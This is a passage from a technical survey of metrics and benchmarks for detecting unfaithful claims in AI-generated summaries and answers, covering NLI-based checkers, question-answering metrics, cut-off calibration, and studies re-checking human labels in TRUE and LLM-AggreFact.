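The maximum also becomes less reliable as the source grows. Suppose an NLI model wrongly assigns strong entailment to one in 100 unrelated sentence pairs, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance that an unsupported summary sentence has at least one false match among M source sentences is then 1 − 0.99^M. This is 15% for an XSum article of 16 sentences and 86% for an arXiv paper of 195. Real mistakes are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

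SummaC-Conv was meant to be less sensitive to single entries, yet it did worse than SummaC-ZS on long documents. On government reports, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUC of 65.3 for SummaC-Conv and 79.4 for SummaC-ZS. This may be because SummaC-Conv counts the source sentences in each score bin. A long report has far more sentences in the lowest bins than the news articles used to train the weights.

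Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested whether checkers benefit from more context. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and added up to two neighbours on each side. On summaries of human-rights judgments, this raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.64 for AlignScore, a newer checker that reads larger chunks, but only from 0.36 to 0.39 for SummaC-ZS. This is expected if SummaC splits the added context into sentences again, because a neighbouring sentence helps only if it entails the claim by itself. Most checkers also gave lower scores to general statements that touched on many parts of a judgment or story. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the higher scores with added context were more accurate, or whether the lower scores for general statements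 were mistaken.

*Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compared scores with human labels on long documents. It used MiniCheck to score each summary sentence against chunks of the source, then moved the chunk boundaries to match the document's structure, as identified by a program that analyses how its parts relate. The AUC rose from 78.7 to 85.2 on arXiv papers and from 83.2 to 87.5 on government reports. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, reached 67.8 and 86.8 on the same two sets. But on groups of news articles, the new boundaries lowered MiniCheck's AUC from 57.7 to 44.8. Each set has fewer than 150 summaries, so some of the differences may be chance, but they are large enough to justify testing several ways of dividing long documents on one's own labelled examples.

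## The TRUE benchmark and the re-checking of its human labels

SummaC's six datasets all contain news summaries, so they can't show whether entailment scores work on other kinds of text. In 2022 researchers at Tel Aviv University, Google and Meta tested this with *TRUE*, which adds dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrasing. A large NLI model narrowly had the highest average score of any single method. The benchmark also helps to explain why two 2020 papers reached different conclusions about whether entailment or question answering better matches human judgement. Other researchers later re-checked some of its human labels and rejected many of them.

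### Eleven datasets in one format

Each item consists of a source, a text to check and a yes/no label. The original annotators had used many kinds of label, which the *TRUE* team converted as follows:

| Dataset | Text to check | Counts as faithful if | Items | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | News summaries | A majority accepts every sentence | 671 | 33.2% |
| SummEval | News summaries | Every expert gives the top mark | 1,600 | 81.6% |
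| MNBM | BBC summaries from the 2020 Google study | A majority finds no hallucination | 2,500 | 10.2% |
| QAGS-C | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | A majority accepts every sentence | 235 | 48.1% |
| QAGS-X | BBC summaries | A majority accepts every sentence | 239 | 48.5% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue replies | The source entails the reply | 836 | 33.7% |
| Q² | Dialogue replies | One researcher accepts the reply | 1,088 | 57.7% |
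| DialFact | Dialogue replies | The evidence supports the reply | 8,689 | 38.5% |
| FEVER | Claims to check against Wikipedia | The evidence supports the claim | 18,209 | 35.1% |
| VitaminC | Claims to check against Wikipedia | The evidence supports the claim | 63,054 | 49.9% |
| PAWS | Reworded Wikipedia sentences | Raters call it a paraphrase | 8,000 | 44.2% |

Some datasets' labels fit TRUE's faithful/unfaithful split better than others. BEGIN has separate labels for generic and off-topic replies, and TRUE counts both as unfaithful, though a generic reply like "That's interesting" makes no false claim. In PAWS, a sentence that leaves out a detail is not a paraphrase but may still be faithful.

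The team chose AUC over correlation because they wanted to test each method as a filter for single texts. AUC covers every possible cut-off, so they could compare very different scores without tuning any of them.

### How the large NLI model did

The NLI model was T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model that the team trained on Adversarial NLI. It took the whole source as the premise. The other two main methods were SummaC-ZS and Q². Q² is a question-answering metric that uses an NLI model to compare the answers from the text with those from the source. Some of the same researchers made both Q² and the dataset of that name. The table gives AUCs out of 100. BERTScore here compares the text with its source, and the last column averages the scores of the three main methods.

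| Dataset | NLI | SummaC-ZS | Q² | QuestEval | BERTScore | Three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 91.2 |
| SummEval | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| MNBM | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 65.3 | 62.8 | 76.6 |
| QAGS-C | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 87.7 |
| QAGS-X | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 56.3 | 49.5 | 84.8 |
| BEGIN | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 84.1 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
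| Q² | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 82.8 |
| DialFact | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 77.3 | 64.2 | 90.4 |
| PAWS | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 69.2 | 77.5 | 91.2 |
| FEVER | 93.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 63.3 | 94.7 |
| VitaminC | 88.3 | 97.9 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 96.1 |
| **Average of the first nine** | **81.5** | **81.4** | **80.7** | **71.4** | **71.4** | **86.0** |

The average leaves out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC-ZS was trained on data from both. Across the other nine datasets, the three main methods average within a point of each other and about ten points above the similarity metrics. The NLI model did best on the two sets of BBC summaries, while Q² did best on PAWS and two of the three dialogue sets. On BEGIN, the third dialogue set, even counting shared words reached 86.4, because faithful replies there share far more words with their sources than unfaithful ones do.

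On the Google study's summaries (MNBM), the NLI model scored 77.9, clearly the best result. SummaC-ZS scored 71.3, but Laban and colleagues measured 58.0 for it on half of the same summaries. The gap between the two SummaC-ZS scores is too large to be chance, and the most likely cause is different software settings.

A smaller T5 trained the same way averaged only 76.8, so the NLI model's success is partly due to its size. All three methods did worse on sources longer than 200 words, but the NLI model and Q² still had an AUC above 82.5 on sources longer than 500 words, which they processed whole. This is further evidence that a well-trained model doesn't need its source split into single sentences.

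Averaging the three scores raised the mean AUC by 4.5 points over the best single method. Averaging works much like a majority vote, since in 85% of the cases where the average was right and at least one method was wrong, only one of the three was wrong. But averaging can dilute a good score with worse ones, as it did on MNBM.

All three methods missed some errors. In one example, the source says that "philately" is the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin, but the reply calls "philately" itself a French word. The reply still scores high because nearly everything in it matches the source. The opposite mistake is common in dialogue, where a harmless remark such as "I've never heard of stamps" can make a faithful reply look unsupported.

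### Entailment against question answering in 2020

Two papers at the same conference in 2020 came to opposite conclusions about which metrics agree with human judgement of BBC summaries. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores agreed with it moderately well and that question-answering scores hardly did. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) found that its question-answering metric was the only measure that correlated with human judgement.

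FEQA hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence. One model writes a question about the hidden phrase, and a second model answers it using the article. The score is the average word overlap between the hidden phrases and the answers. According to one summary, for example, Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a football match. The generated question was "Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?" The answer from the article was Ross Wallace, not Dean Marney, which exposed the error.

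The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | FEQA paper | Google study |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 286 sentences from three systems, all judged meaningful | About 2,000 summaries from four systems, unfiltered |
| Readers | Crowdworkers | Trained annotators |
| Questions | One for each name or noun phrase | About 1.5 per summary |
| NLI model | ESIM | BERT-Large |
| Spearman, question answering | 0.213 | 0.044 |
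| Spearman, entailment | −0.039 | 0.431 |

In each team's comparison, the losing method was a weak version of its kind. ESIM, an older NLI model, had made summaries slightly worse in the 2019 re-ranking test. The Google team's question-answering metric had too few questions to separate good summaries from bad ones. Only about a fifth of its questions were answered correctly from the article. If half of the summaries had one question and half had two, and questions failed independently, around 70% of the summaries would tie at zero. The Google team also kept incoherent summaries, which produce incoherent questions, while Durmus and colleagues kept a sentence only if at least four of five workers found it meaningful.

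FEQA's own result is weaker than it looks, because some of the correlation may reflect which system wrote a sentence. On the BBC articles, readers judged 61% of the sentences by BertSum, the strongest system, to be faithful, against about 40% for the other two. If each system supplied a third of the sentences and the labels were yes/no, a score based only on whether BertSum wrote the sentence would have a correlation of about 0.20. FEQA's Pearson correlation was 0.26. The same calculation for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, with four systems in equal shares, gives 0.27, and FEQA's correlation was 0.32.

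*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) compared metrics with human judgement on 2,250 summaries from nine combinations of system and news source. It used partial correlation to remove agreement that comes only from differences between systems and sources. FEQA's partial correlation with human judgement was 0.00 overall and 0.02 on BBC summaries. QAGS, a similar metric, did little better at 0.06, although the paper that introduced it, *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), had reported much higher correlations for it than for other metrics. The two entailment-based checkers, both trained on artificial data, reached 0.16 and 0.20, which is better but still poor.

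This was not the end for question answering. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, changed one part of such a metric at a time and measured balanced accuracy on a portion of SummaC's benchmark:

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best combination | 77.5% |
| Asks only about names | 66.4% |
| Uses a weaker question generator | 67.0% |
| Doesn't check whether questions are answerable | 67.4% |
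| Requires answers to match word for word | 68.4% |
| Uses the weakest answering model | 75.7% |

Writing good questions matters far more than answering them well. The best question generator wrote long, clumsy questions that stayed close to the summary's wording. More fluent generators sometimes invented details or wrote questions too vague to answer. Without the answerability check, a model has to answer every question, so it may pick a phrase that appears in both texts but in different contexts and miss the error.

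On the test portion, QAFactEval scored 77.8% and the best entailment method scored 75.7%. That lead is small, especially since Fabbri and colleagues had tuned QAFactEval on other summaries from the same benchmark. Combining QAFactEval with SummaC-Conv raised the score to 79.5%, but this required training on labelled examples from each dataset.

QuestEval and QAFactEval also reversed the Google result on the Google study's own labels. QuestEval's Pearson correlation with those labels was 0.45 and QAFactEval's was 0.29, compared with 0.18 for an NLI model that compared single sentences. In *TRUE*, entailment was ahead again, with a larger NLI model given whole articles. So the 2020 papers don't show that either entailment or question answering is better in general. The quality of the particular version matters more, and the two approaches overlap, since Q² uses an NLI model for its last step.

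### A good ranking without a usable cut-off

Someone who wants to block unfaithful texts has to choose a cut-off, and AUC doesn't show whether a cut-off chosen on one kind of text will work on another. Take these invented scores:

| | Faithful texts | Unfaithful texts |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.60 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.20 |

The AUC is 1 in each row. A cut-off of 0.70 classifies every summary correctly but rejects every reply, so balanced accuracy on the replies is 0.5. Personal remarks in dialogue could lower scores in this way.

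In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) measured the effect on nine of the eleven datasets. For each one, he used only the other eight to fit a curve that turns scores into probabilities, then accepted texts with a probability above 0.5. He also tried fitting the curve on part of the same dataset. BLEU in the table measures word overlap.

| Method | AUC | Accuracy, curve from other datasets | Accuracy, curve from same dataset |
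|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 81.5 | 74.0% | 75.7% |
| SummaC-ZS | 81.4 | 73.6% | 77.7% |
| Q² | 80.7 | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| BERTScore | 71.4 | 58.9% | 70.8% |
| BLEU | 66.5 | 56.6% | 66.9% |
| **Average of 11 methods** | **73.9** | **64.0%** | **72.3%** |

Opitz concludes that AUC is too optimistic and notes that the best method changes from NLI to Q². The drop from 81.5 to 74.0 is not good evidence that AUC is too optimistic, because the two numbers measure different things. With bell-shaped scores, an AUC of 81.5 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 74% even at the best cut-off. The last two columns make a fairer comparison. Using the curve from other datasets lowered the NLI model's result by 2 points, or 4 with a more flexible type of curve, and BERTScore's by 12. The objection is therefore more serious for weak metrics than for strong ones.

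A metric can do much worse on a single dataset than its average suggests. On SummEval, BERTScore had an AUC of 77.2 but an accuracy of 21.3%, barely more than the 18.4% it would have got by rejecting every summary. The fitted curve also depends on how common faithful texts are in the data behind it. They are a minority in seven of the nine datasets, so a weak score leads to rejection by default, which causes many errors on SummEval, where 82% of the summaries are faithful.

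Plain accuracy can mislead too. BLEU ranked the Google study's summaries no better than chance (AUC 49.3), yet its accuracy was 89.8%, equal to the share of unfaithful summaries. The NLI model had the best AUC on that dataset but came tenth of eleven on accuracy. When Opitz used kappa, which gives no credit for rejecting everything, the NLI model and Q² tied at 0.41. Whether the winner changes therefore depends on the measure, but either way a user needs some labelled examples from the texts at hand before setting a cut-off.

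### How many of the labels are wrong?

*TRUE* reports that some of the methods' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Of 80 items that all three main methods got wrong, 35 seemed to be mislabelled, as did 27 of 100 items that one or two methods got wrong and 10 of 100 chosen at random. The paper stresses that the high rates apply only to hard items.

If a tenth of the labels in each group were wrong, and the mistakes were unrelated to the scores, the combined method's measured AUC of 86 would correspond to a true value of 95. The error rate can't be 10% on every dataset, because under those assumptions no method could score above 90, and the combined method did on five datasets.

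In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined 160 items from each of four datasets. They had four language models, including GPT-4, label each item, and averaged the results into a combined verdict. Where that verdict differed from the dataset's label, two of the researchers judged the item again without seeing the label or the verdict.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label wrong, according to the researchers |
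|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% |

These percentages work out to 84 wrong labels in 182 disputes, so the researchers sided with the models 46% of the time. When the models were more than 95% confident, the label was wrong in over two thirds of the disputes. The judgements were hard to make. Agreement between the two researchers had a kappa of only 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards.

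The result for MNBM, the set of summaries from the Google study, affects much of the evidence on entailment scores. Only 17 of the 160 summaries in the sample had been labelled faithful, but 27 labels were wrong, so at least ten of the errors must be supported summaries labelled unfaithful. The majority rule may partly explain these errors, since it counts far fewer of the summaries as faithful than the unanimous rule does.

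Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's AUC from 0.81 to 0.93 and lowered an NLI model's from 0.93 to 0.91. Among the nine models tested, GPT-4 rose from third place to first, and the NLI model fell from first to second. However, the procedure favours language models. The researchers re-checked only items where the language models' combined verdict differed from the label, so a correction could only move a label towards that verdict. Mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. GPT-4o, which did not contribute to the verdict, also rose from 0.81 to 0.91, but it may well share GPT-4's biases. The NLI model had an advantage on the old labels, because it had trained on other items from the same datasets and could have learned their annotators' quirks.

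### The 2026 re-adjudication

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, also re-checked the labels in QAGS-C and SummEval, using two newer LLM judges, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words it found. The two judges' verdicts and the dataset's label did not all match on 41 of the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 of the 1,600 in SummEval. Two of the researchers then settled all 41 conflicts from QAGS-C and the first 100 from SummEval.

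Where both judges opposed the label, the adjudicators sided with them in 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval. Counts reconstructed from the paper's percentages show that the kind of disagreement mattered:

| Verdict of both judges | QAGS-C: adjudicators agreed | SummEval: adjudicators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful, against a "faithful" label | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Faithful, against an "unfaithful" label | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
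| **Total** | **15 of 21** | **55 of 63** |

The adjudicators accepted 43 of the 44 errors that both judges had found, but only 27 of the 40 summaries that both had cleared. This may be because the judges found real errors that the annotators had missed, and an unsupported phrase is easy to verify once someone points it out. But the adjudicators saw the original label and the judges' reasons before deciding, and a fluent explanation can lead people to see a fault in a harmless paraphrase. They also had no shared definition of hallucination.

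The rule for ties also favoured the judges. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the outcome was decided by a majority of five votes, with one vote for each adjudicator, one for the original label and one for each of the two judges. When both judges disagreed with the original label and the adjudicators were split, the judges' answer always won by three votes to two.

In QAGS-C, the new verdicts changed 22 of the 235 labels, which raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. The figures for SummEval are much less reliable. Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the 142 unreviewed conflicts would turn out like the first 100, which were not a random sample. Their estimate of 91.0% accuracy for GPT-5 mini is also doubtful, because applying the rates from the reviewed cases to all the conflicts gives about 95%.

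The adjudicators sided with the models much more often than in the blind study by Nahum and colleagues, where the figure was 46%. Better models and the requirement that both judges agree may each explain some of the difference. The adjudicators also saw the judges' reasons, which probably explains some of it, but the two studies used different datasets, so we can't tell how much. A fairer test would hide the models' output from the adjudicators and include summaries on which everyone had agreed. It should also rescore the entailment models, since Atasoy and colleagues tested only LLM judges.

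## LLM-AggreFact: checkers tested on the output of language models

All the texts in *TRUE* and in SummaC's benchmark predate ChatGPT. Newer systems make fewer and different mistakes, so a checker that did well on the old texts may do worse on current ones. Tang, Goyal and colleagues studied this kind of problem in 2022 with AggreFact, which pools labelled news summaries from earlier datasets. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) cite AggreFact in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* as evidence that a checker's accuracy varies with the dataset, the summariser and the type of error.

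Later scores are consistent with this. SummaC-Conv had a balanced accuracy of about 82% on FRANK and SummEval, which include summaries from many older systems. One part of AggreFact has only summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by BART, T5 and PEGASUS, three summarisers from 2019 and 2020. A much larger and newer checker reached only 62% on these summaries. A later re-check suggests that wrong labels explain some of this drop.

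### Eleven datasets

Tang, Laban and Durrett published LLM-AggreFact in 2024, along with a family of checkers called MiniCheck. The benchmark combines eleven datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. The last column of the table shows the percentage of unfaithful claims in the validation set. Where there are several systems, it shows the range from the most to the least faithful.

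| Dataset | Claims to check | Written by | Unfaithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | BART, T5, PEGASUS | 4–18 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence BBC summaries | BART, PEGASUS | 49–52 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | GPT-3.5, open models | 19–20 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | GPT-3.5, open models | 12–22 |
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers, descriptions of businesses | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, open models | 0.6–27 |
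| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | Bing Chat, Perplexity and others | 9–31 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | GPT-4, Bing Chat | 12–34 |
| LFQA | Long answers | WebGPT, GPT-3.5, Alpaca | 7–79 |
| Reveal | Steps in a chain of reasoning | GPT-3, Flan-PaLM, Flan-UL2 | 67–79 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Statements by a chatbot | ChatGPT | 83 |
| WiCE | Sentences from Wikipedia | People | 67 |

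Errors are rare in some of these texts. In RAGTruth, between 0.6% and 3.5% of GPT-4's sentences were unfaithful, depending on the task. In the 2020 Google study, by contrast, about three quarters of the summaries were unfaithful.

The benchmark treats each sentence of a response as a separate claim, except in AggreFact-CNN, where the claim is a whole summary of about three sentences. A checker's overall score is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracy across the eleven datasets, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), which describes a newer checker. The cut-off is 0.5 on every dataset, which is closer to real use than tuning it separately for each dataset, as SummaC's benchmark does.

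### How MiniCheck learns

A MiniCheck model reads a document and a claim and returns the probability that the document supports the claim. This is an entailment score with two classes instead of three, since "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as unsupported. The family includes versions built on RoBERTa, Flan-T5 and a language model with 7 billion parameters. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues report in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) that a version with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact at roughly a 400th of the cost.

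The largest version, MiniCheck-7B, started from the general language model InternLM 2.5. According to *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), MiniCheck's developers then fine-tuned it on 14,000 pairs from Adversarial NLI and 21,000 synthetic examples generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Ordinary NLI data makes up 40% of this fine-tuning data.

Seo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model similar in size to MiniCheck-7B, only on 57,000 Adversarial NLI pairs. On a test set of 1,590 claims, it scored 81.1 out of 100 on macro F1, against 81.2 for MiniCheck-7B. Macro F1 averages a separate score for each of the two labels, much as balanced accuracy does. The two models differ in more than their training data, but the result suggests that a large enough model can learn to check claims from entailment pairs alone, without MiniCheck's synthetic data.

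### Same accuracy, different verdicts

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) looked beyond average scores to examine how five checkers behave: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. They split RAGTruth into its four parts, for a total of 14 datasets.

The two best checkers, MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, were effectively tied. Their average balanced accuracies were 77.4% and 76.2%, or 76.7% and 76.9% when RAGTruth counts as four datasets. But they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both checkers flagged as unfaithful by the number that at least one flagged. This overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9.

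Overlap was lower where unfaithful claims were rare, which simple arithmetic can explain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unfaithful. Two checkers each catch the same 75 of them and wrongly flag 180 of the 900 faithful claims, which gives both a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. If their false alarms are unrelated, they have only about 36 of these in common. Of the 399 claims that at least one checker flags, both flag 111, an overlap of 28%, even though they caught the same errors. Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that the checkers detect different errors. But a developer who reads flagged claims to find out what a system gets wrong will see a different sample with each checker.

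Balanced accuracy also hides how a checker divides its mistakes between missed errors (unfaithful claims that it accepts) and false alarms (faithful claims that it flags):

| Dataset | Checker | Balanced accuracy | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 60.8% | 46.9% | 31.5% |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck-7B | 60.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 59.3% | 3.7% |
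| TofuEval-MediaSum | MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8% | 37.3% | 25.1% |
| FactCheck-GPT | GPT-4 Turbo | 80.0% | 14.5% | 25.6% |
| FactCheck-GPT | MiniCheck-7B | 77.7% | 9.3% | 35.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have practically equal balanced accuracy on the interview summaries in MediaSum, but they make different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo almost never flags a faithful sentence but misses most of the errors. MiniCheck-RoBERTa catches more errors but flags a quarter of the faithful sentences. Someone screening legal summaries would probably prefer MiniCheck-RoBERTa, while someone with little time to review flags would probably prefer GPT-4 Turbo.

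Whether a checker is more accurate on faithful or unfaithful claims also depends on the dataset. On MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo is far more accurate on faithful claims than on unfaithful ones, but on FactCheck-GPT it is less accurate on faithful claims. For both leading checkers, the two accuracies differ by more than 20 points on seven of the 14 datasets.

When errors are rare, most of the sentences a checker flags are false alarms. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, about 5% of sentences are unfaithful. MiniCheck-7B flags 75% of these but also 19% of the faithful ones, so only about one in six of its flags is correct.

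### Estimating how often a system makes mistakes

Many developers use a checker to estimate the percentage of a system's claims that are unfaithful. Godbole and Jia compared such estimates with the human labels. Here are some of the larger errors, and one case where the estimates were good:

| Claims by | People | GPT-4 Turbo | MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summariser in MediaSum | 19.2% | 6.3% | 15.7% | 31.4% |
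| GPT-4 in ExpertQA | 27.4% | 62.1% | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama 2 70B in RAGTruth (answers) | 3.6% | 21.0% | 26.2% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 in LFQA | 78.9% | 62.7% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| WebGPT in LFQA | 7.4% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 9.6% |

The direction of the error follows from the two kinds of mistake. Let e be the true share of unfaithful claims, m the share of these that the checker misses, and f the share of faithful claims that it flags. Then

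estimated share = (1 − m) × e + f × (1 − e)

The estimate is too high when e is below f / (f + m) and too low when e is above it. On MediaSum, this threshold is 40% for MiniCheck-RoBERTa and 6% for GPT-4 Turbo. The true share is about 20% for every summariser on that dataset, so MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimates it and GPT-4 Turbo underestimates it.

A user who knew m and f could calculate the true share, but both vary between datasets and can also vary between systems within a dataset. Godbole and Jia found that a small set of human labels from the same task can reduce the error.

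The very high estimates for ExpertQA may not be entirely due to checker errors. Godbole and Jia cite research which found that annotators often had information the checkers lacked, and that this was a major source of apparent mistakes.

The checkers' errors grow when they score whole responses, because a response counts as faithful only if every sentence in it is. People judged that 49% of the summaries by the first system in the table contained an error. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 79%.

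These errors can change what researchers choose to work on, because a benchmark is useful only if the best system on it can still improve. On MediaSum, the best summariser makes mistakes in 18.6% of its sentences. GPT-4 Turbo's lowest estimate for any system is 6.3%, which would make the task look nearly solved, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa's is 29.7%. A checker's errors can also depend on the size of the system being checked. On RAGTruth's recent news articles, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the lowest error rate among the small systems by 7.3 points, but among the large ones by only 0.8.

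### Comparing two systems

A checker with biased estimates of error rates can still rank systems correctly if the bias is similar for every system. Godbole and Jia tested this by comparing pairs of systems in the eight datasets that had at least six. For each pair, they ran a two-proportion z-test at the 5% level on the human labels to see whether the error rates differed, then ran the same test on the checker's verdicts. They counted a pair as misordered if only one test found a difference, or if the two tests found differences in opposite directions.

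By this count, GPT-4 Turbo misordered 26% of the pairs on average and MiniCheck-7B 20%, although the paper's detailed results for MiniCheck-7B average 23%. In most of these cases, the checker either found a difference that the human labels did not show or missed one that they did. On MediaSum, the human labels showed no difference between any two of the six summarisers, but GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts separated 5 of the 15 pairs. On MeetingBank, the human labels separated 5 pairs and MiniCheck-7B's verdicts separated none. The paper reports that no checker reversed a significant difference, but its results include one reversal, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

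The percentages would be easier to interpret with a human baseline. A second team of annotators would disagree with the first on some pairs, but nobody has measured how often. Many differences between systems are also close to the smallest the test can detect.

Kendall's tau, a different measure, puts the two checkers in the opposite order. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.67 for MiniCheck-7B on the six datasets for which the paper reports it. Tau counts every swap, even between nearly equal systems. In RAGTruth's question-answering part, for example, people found errors in 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's sentences and 8.4% of Mistral 7B's, but MiniCheck-7B flagged 26.2% and 23.9%. With six systems per dataset, neither measure is precise enough to show which checker ranks systems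 better.

### Copied wording

The 2019 re-ranking test suggested that NLI models rely on shared words, and checkers from 2024 show a similar pattern. To measure how much of each claim's wording came from the document, Godbole and Jia calculated the share of the claim's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the document. They then sorted the claims into five groups by this share.

All the checkers rejected more of the faithful claims when little of the wording was copied from the source, and accepted more of the unfaithful ones when most of it was copied. They caught only about half of the errors in the group of summaries with the most copying, and the same was true of long answers.

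In an example from Seo and colleagues, an article describes a photographer, Atif Saeed, who crept up to a lion in a safari park. The article calls the lion "the hunter" and reports that the camera's click alerted the lion to Saeed's presence. The summary copies most of this but ends with the claim that the click "alerted the lion to the hunter's presence". The hunter is the lion, so the sentence is wrong. The language model o3-mini interpreted "the hunter" as Saeed and accepted the sentence.

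Part of this pattern may have causes other than word overlap itself. An unfaithful claim that copies most of its words usually differs from the source in one small detail, which any reader would find hard to spot. A heavily reworded claim takes more interpretation, so annotators may also make more mistakes on it. Either way, a system that rewords its sources well will look less faithful than one that copies them.

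### Splitting long documents

Checkers with a short input limit split a long document into chunks and keep the claim's highest score, much as SummaC does with sentences. A claim that needs evidence from two chunks may then get a low score against each.

MiniCheck-7B can read long documents whole, so Godbole and Jia ran it both ways on documents of more than 500 words. These are some of the results:

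| Dataset | Whole document | Chunks | Faithful claims accepted (whole → chunks) | Unfaithful claims caught (whole → chunks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 85.5% | 76.9% | 84.4% → 63.3% | 86.5% → 90.6% |
| RAGTruth (businesses) | 81.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% → 71.5% | 82.7% → 85.9% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 72.1% | 72.0% | 91.6% → 83.8% | 52.5% → 60.2% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 58.4% | 60.4% | 92.3% → 83.0% | 24.4% → 37.8% |

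The first two columns of figures give balanced accuracy. Chunking made the checker accept 6% fewer claims on average, both faithful and unfaithful. Balanced accuracy fell by only about a point over the 12 datasets with long documents, so on most of them chunking works like a stricter cut-off. The one large drop was on WiCE, whose sentences come from Wikipedia and often combine several facts.

Godbole and Jia looked for the claims most at risk from chunking by checking whether any single chunk contained as many of the claim's word pairs as the full document did. When no chunk did, chunking changed the verdict from faithful to unfaithful for more than 10% of claims on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change stayed below 5%. Anyone who has to split documents can use the same test to choose which claims to recheck.

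### Wrong labels and debatable ones

Godbole and Jia assumed that the human labels were accurate. Five months later, Seo and colleagues tested that assumption. They sampled claims from LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets and from three others with harder material: SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (complex material such as financial tables). They used a language model to discard claims that made no sense without context, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." After further filtering, 1,749 claims remained, about half of them labelled faithful.

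Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, at about four minutes per claim, so they narrowed the search:

1. Four language models judged every claim and explained their verdicts. At least one model contradicted the label for 40% of the claims.
2. Three LLM judges assessed the explanations for completeness, coherence and soundness. Only explanations that passed all three stayed in, which left 344 claims.
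3. Two of the authors read each of these claims and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable.

They concluded that 117 of the 344 claims had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. The model was wrong about the other 68. The two readers initially agreed on only 52% of the claims, and a second round of review settled the cases where one of them had made a mistake.

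At least 6.7% of the sample had wrong labels and 9.1% was ambiguous. The true rates in the sample may be higher, since nobody rechecked the labels that all four models agreed with. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the sample.

The worst case was AggreFact-CNN, where the sample had 47 summaries labelled faithful and 47 labelled unfaithful before the corrections, and 62 faithful, 21 unfaithful and 12 ambiguous after them. If these corrections are right, a checker that made no mistakes would still disagree with about a third of the original "unfaithful" labels. The poor scores on AggreFact-CNN are thus partly a result of bad labels. In the earlier re-check of the Google study's summaries, many supported summaries had also been labelled unfaithful.

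### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous claims by the main cause of the doubt. (The remaining 2.5% fit none of the four kinds.)

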